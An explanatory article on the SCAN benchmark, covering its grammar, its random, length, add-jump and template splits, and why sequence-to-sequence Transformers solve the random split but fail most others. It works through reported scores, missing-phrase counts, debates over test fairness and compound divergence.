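# Why sequence-to-sequence Transformers fail SCAN's length and template splits but solve its random split

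## The SCAN task, its splits and the models tested on it

SCAN is a small artificial language of navigation commands, each with exactly one correct translation into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" translates to JUMP JUMP. Researchers train a neural network on some of the commands, then test it on the others. A Transformer, the kind of network used in current language models, translates nearly all the unseen commands correctly when researchers divide the commands at random. But it usually fails when the unseen commands need longer outputs than any in training, or when they combine familiar words in a way that training left out.

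Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, trained a standard Transformer separately on several splits. It scored over 99% on the random split but under 14% on the length split, a drop they called "significant overfitting". Others explain such failures differently. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, attribute much of the difficulty with length to how the network encodes positions in a sequence. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, attribute poor results on tests of this kind mainly to a lack of variety in the training data.

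### Why the benchmark exists

The dispute behind SCAN dates from 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, attacked connectionism, the idea that the mind is a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. Their main evidence was systematicity, which means that the ability to think one thought brings with it the ability to think related ones. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by arguing that thoughts have parts and a structure, and that mental processes operate on that structure. Connectionist models did not assume either, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such networks might at best describe the hardware on which a symbolic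 mind runs.

Thirty years later, neural networks dominated machine translation but needed enormous training sets. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, suspected that networks needed so much data because they didn't learn general rules for combining words. A person who learns an invented verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice" because they already know what "twice" does to any verb. A network that lacks such a rule may need many examples of "dax" in different settings. Lake and Baroni built SCAN, a simplified version of the earlier CommAI navigation tasks, to test for this ability on data where they controlled every example.

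SCAN measures behaviour, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim concerned internal representations. Vegner and colleagues warn against conflating the two. A network might translate every command correctly by using a shortcut, and Bastings and colleagues argued in 2018 that simple modelling tricks suffice for good SCAN scores. A network might also fail even though part of it represents the commands in a structured way.

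### The grammar and its 20,910 commands

SCAN has 13 input words and six output actions. Four verbs ("walk", "look", "run" and "jump") can stand alone. A fifth, "turn", always needs a direction. "Left" and "right" supply the direction, "opposite" and "around" change how the agent turns, "twice" and "thrice" repeat, and "and" and "after" join two phrases. Lake and Baroni define the meaning of each construction with a rule:

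| Construction | Translation |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| turn left | LTURN |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| turn opposite left | LTURN LTURN |
| jump around left | LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |
| turn around left | LTURN LTURN LTURN LTURN |
| *x* twice | the actions for *x*, two times over |
| *x* thrice | the actions for *x*, three times over |
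| *x* and *y* | the actions for *x*, then those for *y* |
| *x* after *y* | the actions for *y*, then those for *x* |

The other three verbs behave exactly like "jump", and "right" gives RTURN wherever "left" gives LTURN. (The data files use longer names, such as I_JUMP and I_TURN_LEFT.)

Take the command "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice".

1. The word "and" divides the command into "jump around left twice" and "walk opposite right thrice".
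2. "Jump around left" gives LTURN JUMP four times over, which is eight actions.
3. "Twice" repeats those eight, for 16.
4. "Walk opposite right" gives RTURN RTURN WALK, three actions.
5. "Thrice" repeats those three, for nine.
6. "And" puts the 16 before the nine, for an output of 25 actions.

Had the command contained "after" in place of "and", the nine walking actions would have come first.

The number of possible commands follows from the same rules. There are four bare verbs. Each of them takes "left" or "right", which makes eight phrases, and "turn left" and "turn right" bring the directed phrases to ten. Inserting "opposite" gives ten more, and inserting "around" another ten, so there are 4 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 34 basic phrases. Each can appear bare, with "twice" or with "thrice":

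34 × 3 = 102

A full command is either one of these 102 phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after":

102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910

A command can contain only one "and" or "after", and a repetition cannot contain another repetition, so the language is finite. Commands run from one to nine words and outputs from one to 48 actions. The two lengths are only loosely related. For example, the four-word command "jump around left thrice" translates to 24 actions.

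### The splits

A split divides the commands into a training set and a test set. The counts below come from the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. In the names of the template splits, "(verb)" stands for any of "walk", "look", "run" and "jump".

| Split | Training pairs | Test pairs | A training command | A test command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,728 | 4,182 | jump right twice after walk around right thrice | jump opposite right after walk around right thrice |
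| Length | 16,990 | 3,920 | jump around left twice and walk opposite right twice | jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice |
| Add-jump | 14,670 | 7,706 | jump | jump twice |
| Template: "jump around right" | 18,528 | 1,173 | walk around right | jump around right and walk |
| Template: "(verb) right" | 15,225 | 4,476 | walk around right | walk right |
| Template: "(verb) opposite right" | 15,225 | 4,476 | walk opposite left | walk opposite right |
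| Template: "(verb) around right" | 15,225 | 4,476 | walk around left | walk around right |

The random split randomly assigns 80% of the commands to the training set and 20% to the test set, which makes it an in-distribution test. Each test command is a new combination of parts that appear in training. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the split requires only the lowest of the three levels of systematicity that Hadley distinguished in 1994, the ability to handle new combinations in which every word appears in a position it occupied in training.

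In the length split, the training set contains every command whose output has at most 22 actions, and the test set contains those with 24 to 48. No SCAN command has an output of exactly 23 actions. The two example commands in the table differ by one word, which increases the output from 22 actions to 25. Lake and Baroni split the data by output length because it varies far more than command length.

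The add-jump split reproduces the "dax" thought experiment. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) defines its training set as all the pairs without "jump" plus the single pair for "jump" on its own. All longer commands with "jump" go into the test set. Lake and Baroni repeated the lone "jump" pair until it filled a tenth of the training file (1,467 of 14,670 lines), so that the word's rarity could not explain a failure. The split is meant to test the highest level on Hadley's scale, where words appear in positions they never held during training. Lake and Baroni also built a companion split around "turn left".

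In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) suggested that a network that sees a verb in only one context, as in add-jump, may not learn that it is a verb like the others. They regarded this as more a problem of learning new words than of combining known ones, so their template splits use only words with plenty of training examples. In SCAN, "right" modifies a verb, and "around" modifies what "right" does to the verb, so they call words like "around" second-order modifiers. If training covers "walk left", "walk right" and "walk around left", a rule-following learner has what it needs to interpret "walk around right", since "left" and "right" are mirror images everywhere else in the language.

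The four template splits differ in what they hold out. The "jump around right" split holds out a single filler, meaning a word that can occupy the open slot of a template, and keeps "walk around right", "run around right" and "look around right" in training. The other three hold out the whole pattern with every filler. In the "(verb) right" split, the held-out phrase is also shorter than related phrases that stay in training, such as "walk around right". Add-jump, "jump around right" and "(verb) around right" have easily confused names, but they are separate splits with separate training sets.

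The template splits also use a slightly smaller set of commands. "Turn" follows different rules from the other verbs. Loula and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they deleted the "turn" version of the held-out phrase (such as "turn around right") from both the training and test sets, and they kept this change. It removes three of the 102 phrases, which leaves a total of 99 + 2 × 99² = 19,701 commands for each template split.

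Researchers disagree about whether a learner should be expected to pass these tests. Lake and Baroni consider the length and add-jump tests fair because the training data include examples of every modifier and connective in the test commands. In 2019, Geiger and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which a training set is fair if a baseline learner could obtain a complete mapping from it. This learner stores each function with the arguments it has appeared with, in a kind of recursive lookup table. Moisio and colleagues think this standard is too strict as a requirement. They add that Geiger and colleagues describe it inconsistently, as sufficient for fairness in one place and as a minimal requirement in another.

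### The networks

Lake and Baroni first tested recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and carry a running summary forward. They tried simple recurrent networks, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units. They varied the size and other settings to obtain 180 configurations, and trained each up to five times. An LSTM with two layers of 200 units did best overall, and Loula and colleagues reused it for the template splits. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) extended the tests to convolutional networks, which process a sequence through sliding windows.

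*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network without recurrence or convolution, designed to translate between human languages. Its encoder turns the command into a set of vectors, one per word, and its decoder uses those vectors to produce the actions. The network is called "sequence-to-sequence" because it maps one sequence to another, possibly of a different length.

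Information moves between positions through attention. For each word, a layer computes three vectors, known as the query, the key and the value. It compares the word's query with the keys of all the words, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d is the number of entries in a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. Each layer runs several of these operations, called "heads", in parallel. The decoder attends to the actions it has produced so far and to the encoder's vectors. For example, while it produces the later actions of "walk opposite right thrice", it can draw directly on the vector for "thrice".

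Attention alone does not take word order into account, so without further information the encoder could not distinguish "walk after run" from "run after walk". Vaswani and colleagues therefore add to each word's vector a pattern of sine and cosine values that depends on the word's index in the sequence, a method called absolute position encoding. They preferred sines and cosines to learned patterns because they thought the network might then handle sequences longer than those in training, which is what the length split tests. Relative position encoding instead supplies the distance between two tokens (single words or actions) when the network compares them.

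Csordás and colleagues test both schemes, as well as Universal Transformers, which, unlike standard Transformers, use the same weights for every layer.

Transformers for SCAN are smaller than the original translation model, which had six encoder layers, six decoder layers and vectors of 512 numbers. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) uses two encoder layers and two decoder layers with two heads per layer, and *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) uses four layers, four heads and vectors of 256 numbers. These baselines start from random weights and train on SCAN alone, so they begin with no information about English, such as that "jump" is a verb. Some experiments use decoder-only Transformers, such as those in *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), which process the command, a separator and the actions as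 one continuous sequence.

The network, whatever its design, produces its output one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual procedure, greedy decoding, picks the most probable one and feeds it back as input for the next step. One possible token is the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which stops the output. In ordinary training an EOS token follows the last action of every example, so the network has to learn when to stop as well as which actions to produce. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) treats these as separate abilities, because a network can produce the right actions and still stop too early.

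The standard score, exact match, counts an output as correct only if every action is right and the EOS token comes in the right place, so it does not separate wrong actions from a misplaced EOS. It also penalizes long outputs heavily. A network with an independent 1% chance of error at each token would get about 95% of four-action outputs right, counting the EOS token, but only about 61% of 48-action outputs. Because exact match gives no partial credit, a score near zero could come from outputs that are nearly right or from nonsense.

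To isolate the stopping problem, Lake and Baroni introduced an oracle-length test. Whenever their network predicted the EOS token too soon, they took the next most probable action instead, until the output reached the correct length. Newman and colleagues get the same effect in Transformers by setting the EOS token's probability to zero and cutting the output at the correct length. If a network fails the ordinary test but passes this one, it predicted the right actions but ended the output in the wrong place.

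## Scores reported on each split

Researchers train a separate copy of a standard network for each SCAN split. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues trained a new model for each experiment in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), and Noviello and colleagues did the same with their baseline Transformer. The Transformer's scores of 99.85% on the random split and 13.58% on the length split therefore come from two networks with the same design, trained on different commands.

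### Recurrent networks

On the random split, Lake and Baroni's best network, an LSTM, translated an average of 99.8% of the test commands correctly over five runs. The LSTM that did best across all their experiments scored 99.7%, and about 93% when trained on only 4% of the commands, or roughly 840 examples.

The same LSTM design scored only 13.8% on the length split. The best of the 180 configurations, a small gated recurrent network with attention, scored 20.8%. The LSTM's training accuracy was above 99.5% in each of the key experiments, so the low test scores were not due to a failure to learn the training data.

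Loula and colleagues then trained this LSTM on the four template splits, five times each. They arranged the splits in order of expected difficulty:

- "jump around right": 98.43%
- "(verb) right": 23.49%
- "(verb) opposite right": 47.62%
- "(verb) around right": 2.46%

The first and last scores differ by 96 points, although both splits test the phrase "around right". The LSTM saw that phrase with other verbs during training only in the first split. Loula and colleagues concluded that the network could apply a known phrase to a new verb but could not work out an unseen phrase from its separate words.

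Loula and colleagues expected the two middle scores to be in the opposite order. "Run right" is about as simple as a two-word command gets, and the LSTM had seen "run left", "run opposite right" and "run around right", yet it usually failed. Output length cannot explain this failure, because the held-out phrase is shorter than the related phrases in the training set. Length may still matter elsewhere, since they suggest that "opposite right" was easier than "around right" because the network has to repeat the relevant step twice instead of four times.

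### Standard Transformers

Three other sets of results can be compared with those of Noviello and colleagues. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, tuned a plain Transformer on SCAN as a baseline for their modified versions. Keysers and colleagues tested a plain Transformer on SCAN and on a larger dataset of their own. Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, extended those tests to the individual SCAN splits. For comparison, they also trained T5-small, a Transformer with about 60 million parameters, from scratch instead of starting from its usual weights, which are pretrained on English text.

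The table gives the percentage of test commands that each network translated exactly. In the Keysers and Furrer column, the random-split score comes from Keysers and colleagues, the 0% on length appears in both papers, and the other scores come from Furrer and colleagues. The LSTM column is the recurrent baseline.

| Split | LSTM | Noviello and colleagues | Chaabouni and colleagues | Keysers and colleagues; Furrer and colleagues | T5-small from scratch |
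|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.7 | 99.85 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |
| Length | 13.8 | 13.58 ± 0.01 | about 10 | 0.0 | 19.4 ± 0.8 |
| Add-jump | 0.1 | 0.40 ± 0.13 | 3.4 ± 2.0 | 1.0 ± 0.6 | 1.4 ± 0.8 |
| Add "turn left" | 90.3 | – | – | 99.6 ± 0.8 | 45.7 ± 15.4 |
| "jump around right" | 98.4 ± 0.5 | – | – | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| "(verb) right" | 23.5 ± 8.1 | – | – | 92.0 ± 15.1 | 44.6 ± 11.2 |
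| "(verb) opposite right" | 47.6 ± 17.7 | 3.09 ± 3.01 | – | 3.0 ± 6.8 | 30.5 ± 8.7 |
| "(verb) around right" | 2.5 ± 2.7 | – | 97.6 ± 1.5 | 53.3 ± 10.9 | 5.3 ± 4.6 |

The margins from Noviello and Chaabouni are standard errors, which shrink as the number of runs grows. The other margins are standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary from run to run.

Noviello and colleagues call their template split "temp_or" and never spell the name out. It is almost certainly "(verb) opposite right", since "template_opposite_right" is the only name in TensorFlow's catalogue that fits the abbreviation. The scores also support this reading, since Furrer and colleagues likewise found about 3% on "opposite right", against 53.3% on "around right".

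The spread across runs also looks similar. A standard error of 3.01 on a mean of 3.09 is possible over four runs only if one run scored about 12% and the other three scored almost nothing. Furrer and colleagues repeated most of their experiments five times. If they did so here, their figures imply one run near 15% and four near zero. The 3% average therefore comes from a network that nearly always fails completely and occasionally succeeds in part.

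All the plain Transformers solve the random split, but they all fail add-jump, and none scores above 20% on the length split. Keysers and colleagues reached 100.0% on the random split with about 8,000 training commands, half the usual number. They also built splits that maximize compound divergence, which measures from 0 to 1 how much the frequencies of word combinations differ between the training and test sets. With the same number of training commands, the Transformer's accuracy fell from 100.0% on their random split to 1.1% on these splits.

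In contrast to add-jump, the plain Transformer scores 99.6% on the companion split, which holds out longer commands with "turn left". Lake and Baroni noted that during training a network produces the action for "turn left" in response to many other commands. It produces JUMP during training only for the single word "jump".

Plain Transformers do well on some template splits and badly on others. They solve "jump around right" and usually do well on "(verb) right", where the LSTM did badly. They do badly on "(verb) opposite right", where the LSTM translated nearly half the commands correctly. On "(verb) around right", their scores range from almost zero to almost perfect. The order of difficulty differs between the two networks, so no single ranking of the splits can explain the scores.

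### Why "around right" scores disagree

The 97.6% from Chaabouni and colleagues is the most surprising number in the table. A lower figure comes from *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, which reports that preprocessing the commands raised a Transformer's accuracy on this split to about 20%, a significant improvement over the plain baseline. That baseline must therefore have scored below 20%. The four Transformers differ in several ways at once:

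| Transformer | Size | How the researchers chose the settings | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaabouni and colleagues (97.6%) | 4 to 8 layers, vectors of 128 or 256 numbers | Best average score on the test set, 3 runs per setting | 250 passes over the data |
| Furrer and colleagues, plain (53.3%) | 2 layers, vectors of 128 numbers | Random split of a different dataset | 35,000 steps |
| *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (below 20%) | 4 layers, vectors of 256 numbers | – | 30 passes over the data |
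| Furrer and colleagues, T5-small (5.3%) | About 60 million parameters | Training length set on SCAN's random split | About 20,000 steps |

(The settings for the plain Transformer in the second row are those that Keysers and colleagues published.)

Model size does not explain the order of the scores. The largest network has the lowest score, and the network that scored below 20% is about as large as the smaller ones in Chaabouni and colleagues' search. T5-small also represents position differently from the standard design, so its score does not isolate the effect of size.

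Long training may be necessary for a high score, but it is not sufficient. Chaabouni and colleagues trained for eight times as many passes as the *Constructions* paper, which could help explain the difference in their scores. But Furrer and colleagues trained T5-small for 20,000 steps on batches of 131,072 tokens, which amounts to hundreds of passes through so small a dataset, and the model still scored 5.3%.

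The choice of settings matters more, for two reasons. First, Chaabouni and colleagues varied the encoder and decoder independently, giving up to 576 combinations, and reported the one with the best test accuracy. Selecting the best result inflates the score, because some of the differences between results are luck. Second, some settings must really be better than others. If they were all equally good, and runs scattered around 53.3% as widely as those of Furrer and colleagues, the best of 576 three-run averages would be in the low 70s, well short of 97.6%.

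The other reason is that the two ways of choosing settings measure different things. Keysers and colleagues tuned their networks on a random split of their own dataset of English questions and database queries, then kept the settings fixed for SCAN. They argue that tuning on the test distribution only measures whether a design can be made to generalize in one particular way, because information about the test leaks into the settings. On that view, 97.6% shows that a plain Transformer can learn "around right" from this training set, while 53.3% is a better guide to how it performs when the test isn't known in advance.

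*CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* reports a search over about 2,500 configurations of a convolutional network. The leading configurations all scored close to 100% on SCAN's random split, with little variation, but their scores on the "around right" split varied widely, both between configurations and between runs of the same one. Random-split scores therefore would not have helped identify the settings that handle unseen phrases better.

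Selecting on test scores favors the model, which also makes its failures more informative. Chaabouni and colleagues used the same grid and selection procedure on add-jump, and their best plain Transformer scored 3.4%, so whatever lets a well-chosen Transformer solve "around right" does not carry over to "jump".

The "turn" phrases that Loula and colleagues removed can't explain the disagreement. The baseline in *Constructions* was trained on 15,225 commands, the same number as in the public file, which leaves those phrases out. It therefore had the easier version and still did badly. If Chaabouni and colleagues had put the "turn" phrases back, their task would probably have been harder.

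The gap between 53.3% and 97.6% could still come from differences in the layers, the learning rate, the starting weights or the other defaults of three or four software packages. None of these papers varies these settings one at a time and reports the effect on a plain Transformer, so the cause is unknown. Furrer and colleagues say they could not explain the gap between their own two Transformers without further work.

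### Why length scores stop near 20%

The scores on the length split differ less than they seem to. The Keysers and Furrer papers share several authors and the same network settings, so their two reports of 0% are best counted as one finding. Chaabouni and colleagues mention about 10%, and Noviello and colleagues found 13.58% with almost no variation over four runs. Chance differences between runs are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 0% and 13.58%. The cause is hard to identify because Noviello and colleagues do not separately describe their baseline's size or settings.

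At the upper end of the range, T5-small scored 19.4%. Furrer and colleagues also tested the Evolved Transformer, a variant that an automated search derived from the standard design, and it scored 19.8% with a standard deviation of 0.0. Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network scored only slightly higher, at 20.8%.

The grammar suggests why such different networks stop at about the same point. A phrase like "jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so it cannot occur anywhere in a training set with a limit of 22. There are eight such phrases (four verbs and two directions). The number of full commands that contain at least one of them is

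8 + 2 × (102² − 94²) = 3,144

The length split's test set has 3,920 commands. Of these, 3,144 contain a phrase that by itself exceeds the training limit of 22 actions. The remaining 776 join two phrases that each fit within the limit, such as "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice". They make up 19.8% of the test set, which matches the Evolved Transformer's score.

This match doesn't prove that the Evolved Transformer solved exactly those 776 commands, since Furrer and colleagues do not break down its score. But Lake and Baroni did break down their LSTM's score, and the pattern fits. Its accuracy dropped sharply between outputs of 25 and 26 actions, and every SCAN command with a 26-action output contains one of the eight missing phrases. The LSTM succeeded only on commands of eight or nine words, and all 776 of the remaining commands are that long.

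If this reading is correct, the Transformers that score between 0% and 20% differ mainly in how well they join two familiar phrases into an output longer than any they have produced before. They all fail almost completely on the other four-fifths of the test set, which requires a phrase that never appeared in training.

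## What each training set leaves out

The length split's training set lacks long outputs, and it also lacks all eight phrases of the form "(verb) around (direction) thrice". At least one of these phrases appears in 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands (80.2%). Newman et al. and Csordás et al. both give the 80% figure. The other counts here and below were calculated from the grammar, not taken from a paper.

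The parts of the missing phrases are common in the same training set:

| Phrase | Actions | Training commands that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| jump around left | 8 | 343 |
| jump around left twice | 16 | 265 |
| jump opposite left thrice | 9 | 343 |
| turn around left thrice | 12 | 337 |
| jump around left thrice | 24 | 0 |

The other 776 test commands, which join two familiar phrases, have outputs of 24, 25, 28 or 32 actions. Even these commands test more than length, because the structure of a SCAN command determines the length of its output. For example, "(verb) around (direction) twice" always takes 16 actions and "(verb) opposite (direction) thrice" always takes nine, so no training command joins these two phrases.

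Lake and Baroni use this pairing as their example of a fair test, but it belongs to the easier fifth of the test set. For the other four-fifths, the training set contains every word in the test commands but not every phrase.

Newman and colleagues therefore made ten more length splits, with cutoffs from 24 to 40 actions, so that training would include some examples of the missing pattern. The first few cutoffs change its supply quickly:

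| Longest training output | Training commands with "(verb) around (direction) thrice" | Test commands | Share of test commands with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 3,920 | 80.2% |
| 24 | 8 | 3,584 | 87.5% |
| 25 | 200 | 3,136 | 93.9% |
| 26 | 712 | 2,624 | 92.7% |

At a cutoff of 24, each of the eight phrases occurs once, as a complete command, much as "jump" does in the add-jump split. At 25, each phrase can also join any of the six phrases that take one action, such as "walk" or "turn left". With two orders and two connectives, each phrase gains 24 commands, which brings the total for all eight to 8 × 25 = 200. At 26, each can also join any of the 16 phrases that take two actions, which adds 512 commands.

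Raising the cutoff thus allows longer training outputs and also adds a pattern that most of the test set depends on. If a network improves between cutoffs of 22 and 26, the pattern may have helped more than the extra length. Csordás and colleagues do attribute their low scores at cutoffs of 22 through 25 to unseen combinations.

### Missing phrases in the other splits

The same method works for the template splits. Without the three "turn" phrases that Loula and colleagues removed, the "(verb) around right" split has 99 phrases. It holds out 12 of them (four verbs, each bare, with "twice" or with "thrice"), so 87 remain for training. The test set consists of the 12 phrases alone, plus every joined command that contains at least one of them:

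12 + 2 × (99² − 87²) = 4,476

This equals the published size of the test set. The table applies the calculation to every split, including the "turn left" companion to add-jump.

| Split | Phrases that never occur in training | Test commands that contain one |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 of 4,182 |
| Length | 8 | 3,144 of 3,920 |
| Add-jump | 20 | 7,380 of 7,706 |
| Add "turn left" | 2 | 810 of 1,208 |
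| Template: "jump around right" | 3 | 1,173 of 1,173 |
| Each of the other three template splits | 12 | 4,476 of 4,476 |

The zeros for the random split are nearly certain but not guaranteed. Each phrase occurs in 407 of the 20,910 commands. About 326 of those land in the training set, and the chance that all 407 land in the test set is negligible. Lake and Baroni give the example of the test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", which is not in the training set, although they found each of its parts there 83 times.

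Phrases remain well covered even in much smaller random samples. When Lake and Baroni trained on 2% of the commands, every phrase in the test set also occurred in training, eight times on average. With 1% of the commands, one phrase was missing and the average was four. Yet their LSTM scored about 54% with the 2% sample and about 5% with the 1% sample, so a few occurrences of each phrase in training were not enough for that network.

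A missing phrase does not guarantee failure. Every test command in the "jump around right" split contains a phrase that is missing from training, yet plain Transformers solve that split. They also solve the "turn left" split, where two-thirds of the test commands contain a missing phrase. In both cases, training includes close substitutes, such as "walk around right" for "jump around right". Training for the "(verb) around right" split includes no close substitutes, so the network has to infer the meaning of "around right" from commands that don't contain it.

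### Why the training data do not determine the rule

In the "(verb) around right" split, 4,785 of the 15,225 training commands contain "around", and the next word is always "left". At least two rules fit these commands perfectly:

- "Around" combines with a direction. The agent turns in that direction and performs the action, four times over.
- "Around left" is a single unit. The agent turns left and performs the action, four times over.

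The first rule translates "walk around right" correctly. The second gives no translation for it, but a network that has learned the second rule must still output something. Both rules translate every training command correctly, so training accuracy can't distinguish them. This is an example of underdetermination, in which the data fit several rules that give different results on new cases.

The evidence for the first rule is indirect. For all 10,440 training commands without "around", exchanging "left" and "right" in the command and LTURN and RTURN in its output gives another correct pair from the training set. Loula and colleagues therefore say that the network must internalize the symmetry between "left" and "right" to pass the test. But the mirror image of a command with "around left" is a command with "around right", and the split removes all of those from training. Only a learner that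 already prefers symmetrical rules will extend the pattern to the removed commands. More training on the same commands won't create that preference unless something in the network or the training method favors it.

The length split's training set also fits more than one rule. A rule that translates every command as intended but stops after 22 actions fits all 16,990 training pairs. So does a rule that repeats "jump around left" only twice when the next word is "thrice". Most people would reject both as absurd, but they would be relying on their expectations of what rules look like.

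Whether a training set covers a test command depends on which differences the learner ignores. Keysers and colleagues measured coverage on a smaller version of the length split. They treated all verbs as interchangeable, as well as "left" and "right", "around" and "opposite", and "twice" and "thrice". By that measure, the training set covers 100% of the test patterns. For a learner that distinguishes "around" from "opposite", most test commands contain something new.

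*Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) makes a similar count for COGS, a dataset that pairs English sentences with logical formulas. Without training a model, the study checks whether the training set covers each of 21 types of test sentence after treating certain structures or words as equivalent. When words move to a new argument position, coverage reaches 99.8% to 100% once the analysis identifies structures by the role of the argument. In five other types, a word that appears only alone in training appears in a full sentence at test, as "jump" does in add-jump. The study's structural equivalences cover none of these five types, but coverage reaches 100% once the analysis also groups words into classes. A learner that fails to recognize "jump" as a verb like "walk" therefore lacks different information from one that fails to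 connect "around left" with "around right".

### Whether the tests are fair

If several rules fit the training data, it may be unreasonable to blame a network for learning the wrong one. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) proposed a condition that prevents this problem. They represent each input as a tree with words at the leaves and, at every other node, a function that combines the values from the nodes below. A training set meets the condition if, for every function in the tree and every combination of values it can receive, at least one training example applies the function to those values.

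The lookup-table learner can then solve the task by looking up one result after another, from the leaves of a new example to the top. During training, it needs the correct value at every node, not just the final answer.

A simple example of fair training data uses eight logical sentences such as "true implies not false". In each sentence, "implies" receives one truth value directly and another from either "not" or a dummy operator that changes nothing. Because "implies" receives only truth values, "not false" and plain "true" are the same input to it. Four well-chosen sentences are therefore enough for a fair training set, since they cover all four pairs of truth values for "implies" and both possible inputs for "not" and the dummy operator.

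Geiger and colleagues do not apply the condition to SCAN, but they reject a similar test from Bowman (2013), which held out every example whose premise and conclusion contained a particular combination of quantifiers, such as "all" and "some". They call this unfair because the training data never shows how that combination behaves. The "(verb) around right" split fails the condition for the same reason, since "around" is never followed by "right" during training.

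Taken literally, however, the condition also excludes tests that Transformers pass. In the "jump around right" split, the training set combines "around right" with three verbs but never with "jump". Even the random split fails the condition, because the function for "and" takes two action sequences, and a random 80% of the commands does not include every possible pair. The condition suits tasks where a function's inputs come from a short list, such as truth values, but SCAN's functions pass along whole action sequences.

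Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success either. Geiger and colleagues built a fair dataset in which a network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training data contained everything their simple lookup learner needed to solve the task perfectly, but four standard networks scored between 47% and 54% on the test set. One of them, an LSTM, had reached 98% on the training set. Two networks designed around the structure of the task scored 80% and 90%. None of the six networks was a Transformer.

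Moisio and colleagues accept that the condition is sufficient for a fair test but deny that it is necessary. They interpret it less literally, counting a new input to a function as fair if it has the same form as earlier inputs. A fair test could then use a new noun as the subject of a sentence, but not a new kind of phrase. They consider even this too strict, because people understand new structures all the time. Their example is a sentence whose subject is a long clause about a hedgehog that ate most of a cake and then went to sleep in its burrow. Readers can follow it, though few will have seen a subject with that exact structure. Since the aim is human-like generalization, they think it reasonable to expect the same of networks.

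By contrast, Jabbar and colleagues argued in 2025 that one COGS test of this kind is not well-posed. In that test, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test set. As evidence, they showed that the test becomes easier when some test examples are added to the training set, and that models pretrained on ordinary English pass it. Moisio and colleagues reply that such results show the test is hard, not that it is ill-posed.

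The comparison with people is the better argument for keeping SCAN's harder splits, but people have a lifetime of experience with English, while the Transformer has been trained only on SCAN. People may choose the intended rule because of preferences they bring to the task. If so, a network's failure shows that it lacks those preferences, but it might be able to learn them from richer data.

### Compound divergence

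Compound divergence is a matter of degree, unlike fairness, which is yes-or-no. Keysers and colleagues call the rules that generate a command its atoms, and the ways those rules combine its compounds. They argue that a good test of compositional generalization should use each atom with about the same frequency in training and testing but combine the atoms as differently as possible.

To compare two sets, they list the relative frequency of each compound in the training set (*p*) and in the test set (*q*). They reduce the weight of compounds that nearly always occur inside the same larger compound, so that they don't count the same thing twice. The overlap between the two lists is the Chernoff coefficient, a sum over all compounds *k*:

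C_α = Σ p_k^α × q_k^(1−α)

Compound divergence is one minus this overlap, with α set to 0.1:

D_C = 1 − Σ p_k^0.1 × q_k^0.9

The result is 0 if the frequencies match exactly and 1 if the sets have no compounds in common. Because the exponent on *p* is small, whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often. For instance, a compound 100 times rarer in training than in the test set still contributes 63% of the overlap it would at equal frequencies, because 0.01^0.1 ≈ 0.63. If it never occurs in training, it contributes nothing. Atom divergence uses the same formula with α = 0.5, which treats the two sets alike.

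Keysers and colleagues calculated both measures for several ways of splitting SCAN, with about 8,000 training commands and 1,000 test commands in each case:

| Split | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| By output length | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| By command length | 0.106 | 0.380 |
| Maximum compound divergence (three splits) | 0.014–0.020 | 0.734–0.736 |

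Another series of splits raised compound divergence from near zero to the maximum in steps of 0.1, while keeping atom divergence at 0.02 or less. On these splits, an LSTM with attention, a Transformer and a Universal Transformer all stayed close to 100% accuracy up to a compound divergence of about 0.2 and then declined. At the maximum, the Universal Transformer (1.2%) and the LSTM (6.1%) did little better than the plain Transformer.

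The plot shows accuracy declining gradually from the random split to the harder splits. It also suggests that length alone does not explain the failures. On the same paper's larger dataset of English questions, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length accounted for 11% to 22%.

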